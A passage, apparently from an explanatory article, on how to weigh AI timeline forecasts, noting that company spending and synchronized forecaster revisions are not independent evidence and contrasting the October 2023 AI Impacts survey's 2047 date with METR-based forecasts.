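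Company spending is not always an independent signal either, because the biggest investors in AI are often the companies making the boldest predictions. A company may also spend mainly because it fears that a rival will develop advanced AI first.

Forecasters have also tended to revise their views at the same time. FutureSearch attributes the general move toward earlier dates in early 2026 to rapid progress at Anthropic. If that is right, the forecasters were responding sensibly to real news, but because they were responding to the same news, their revisions are mostly one piece of evidence rather than many independent ones.

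A reader can reduce double counting by checking what each forecaster relied on and when. The AI Impacts respondents answered in October 2023, 17 months before METR published its chart, so their answers can't depend on it. But they answered after the release of ChatGPT, which also influenced other forecasters. The survey is still the more independent source, and its date of 2047 is about two decades later than the dates given by forecasters who rely heavily on METR's work.
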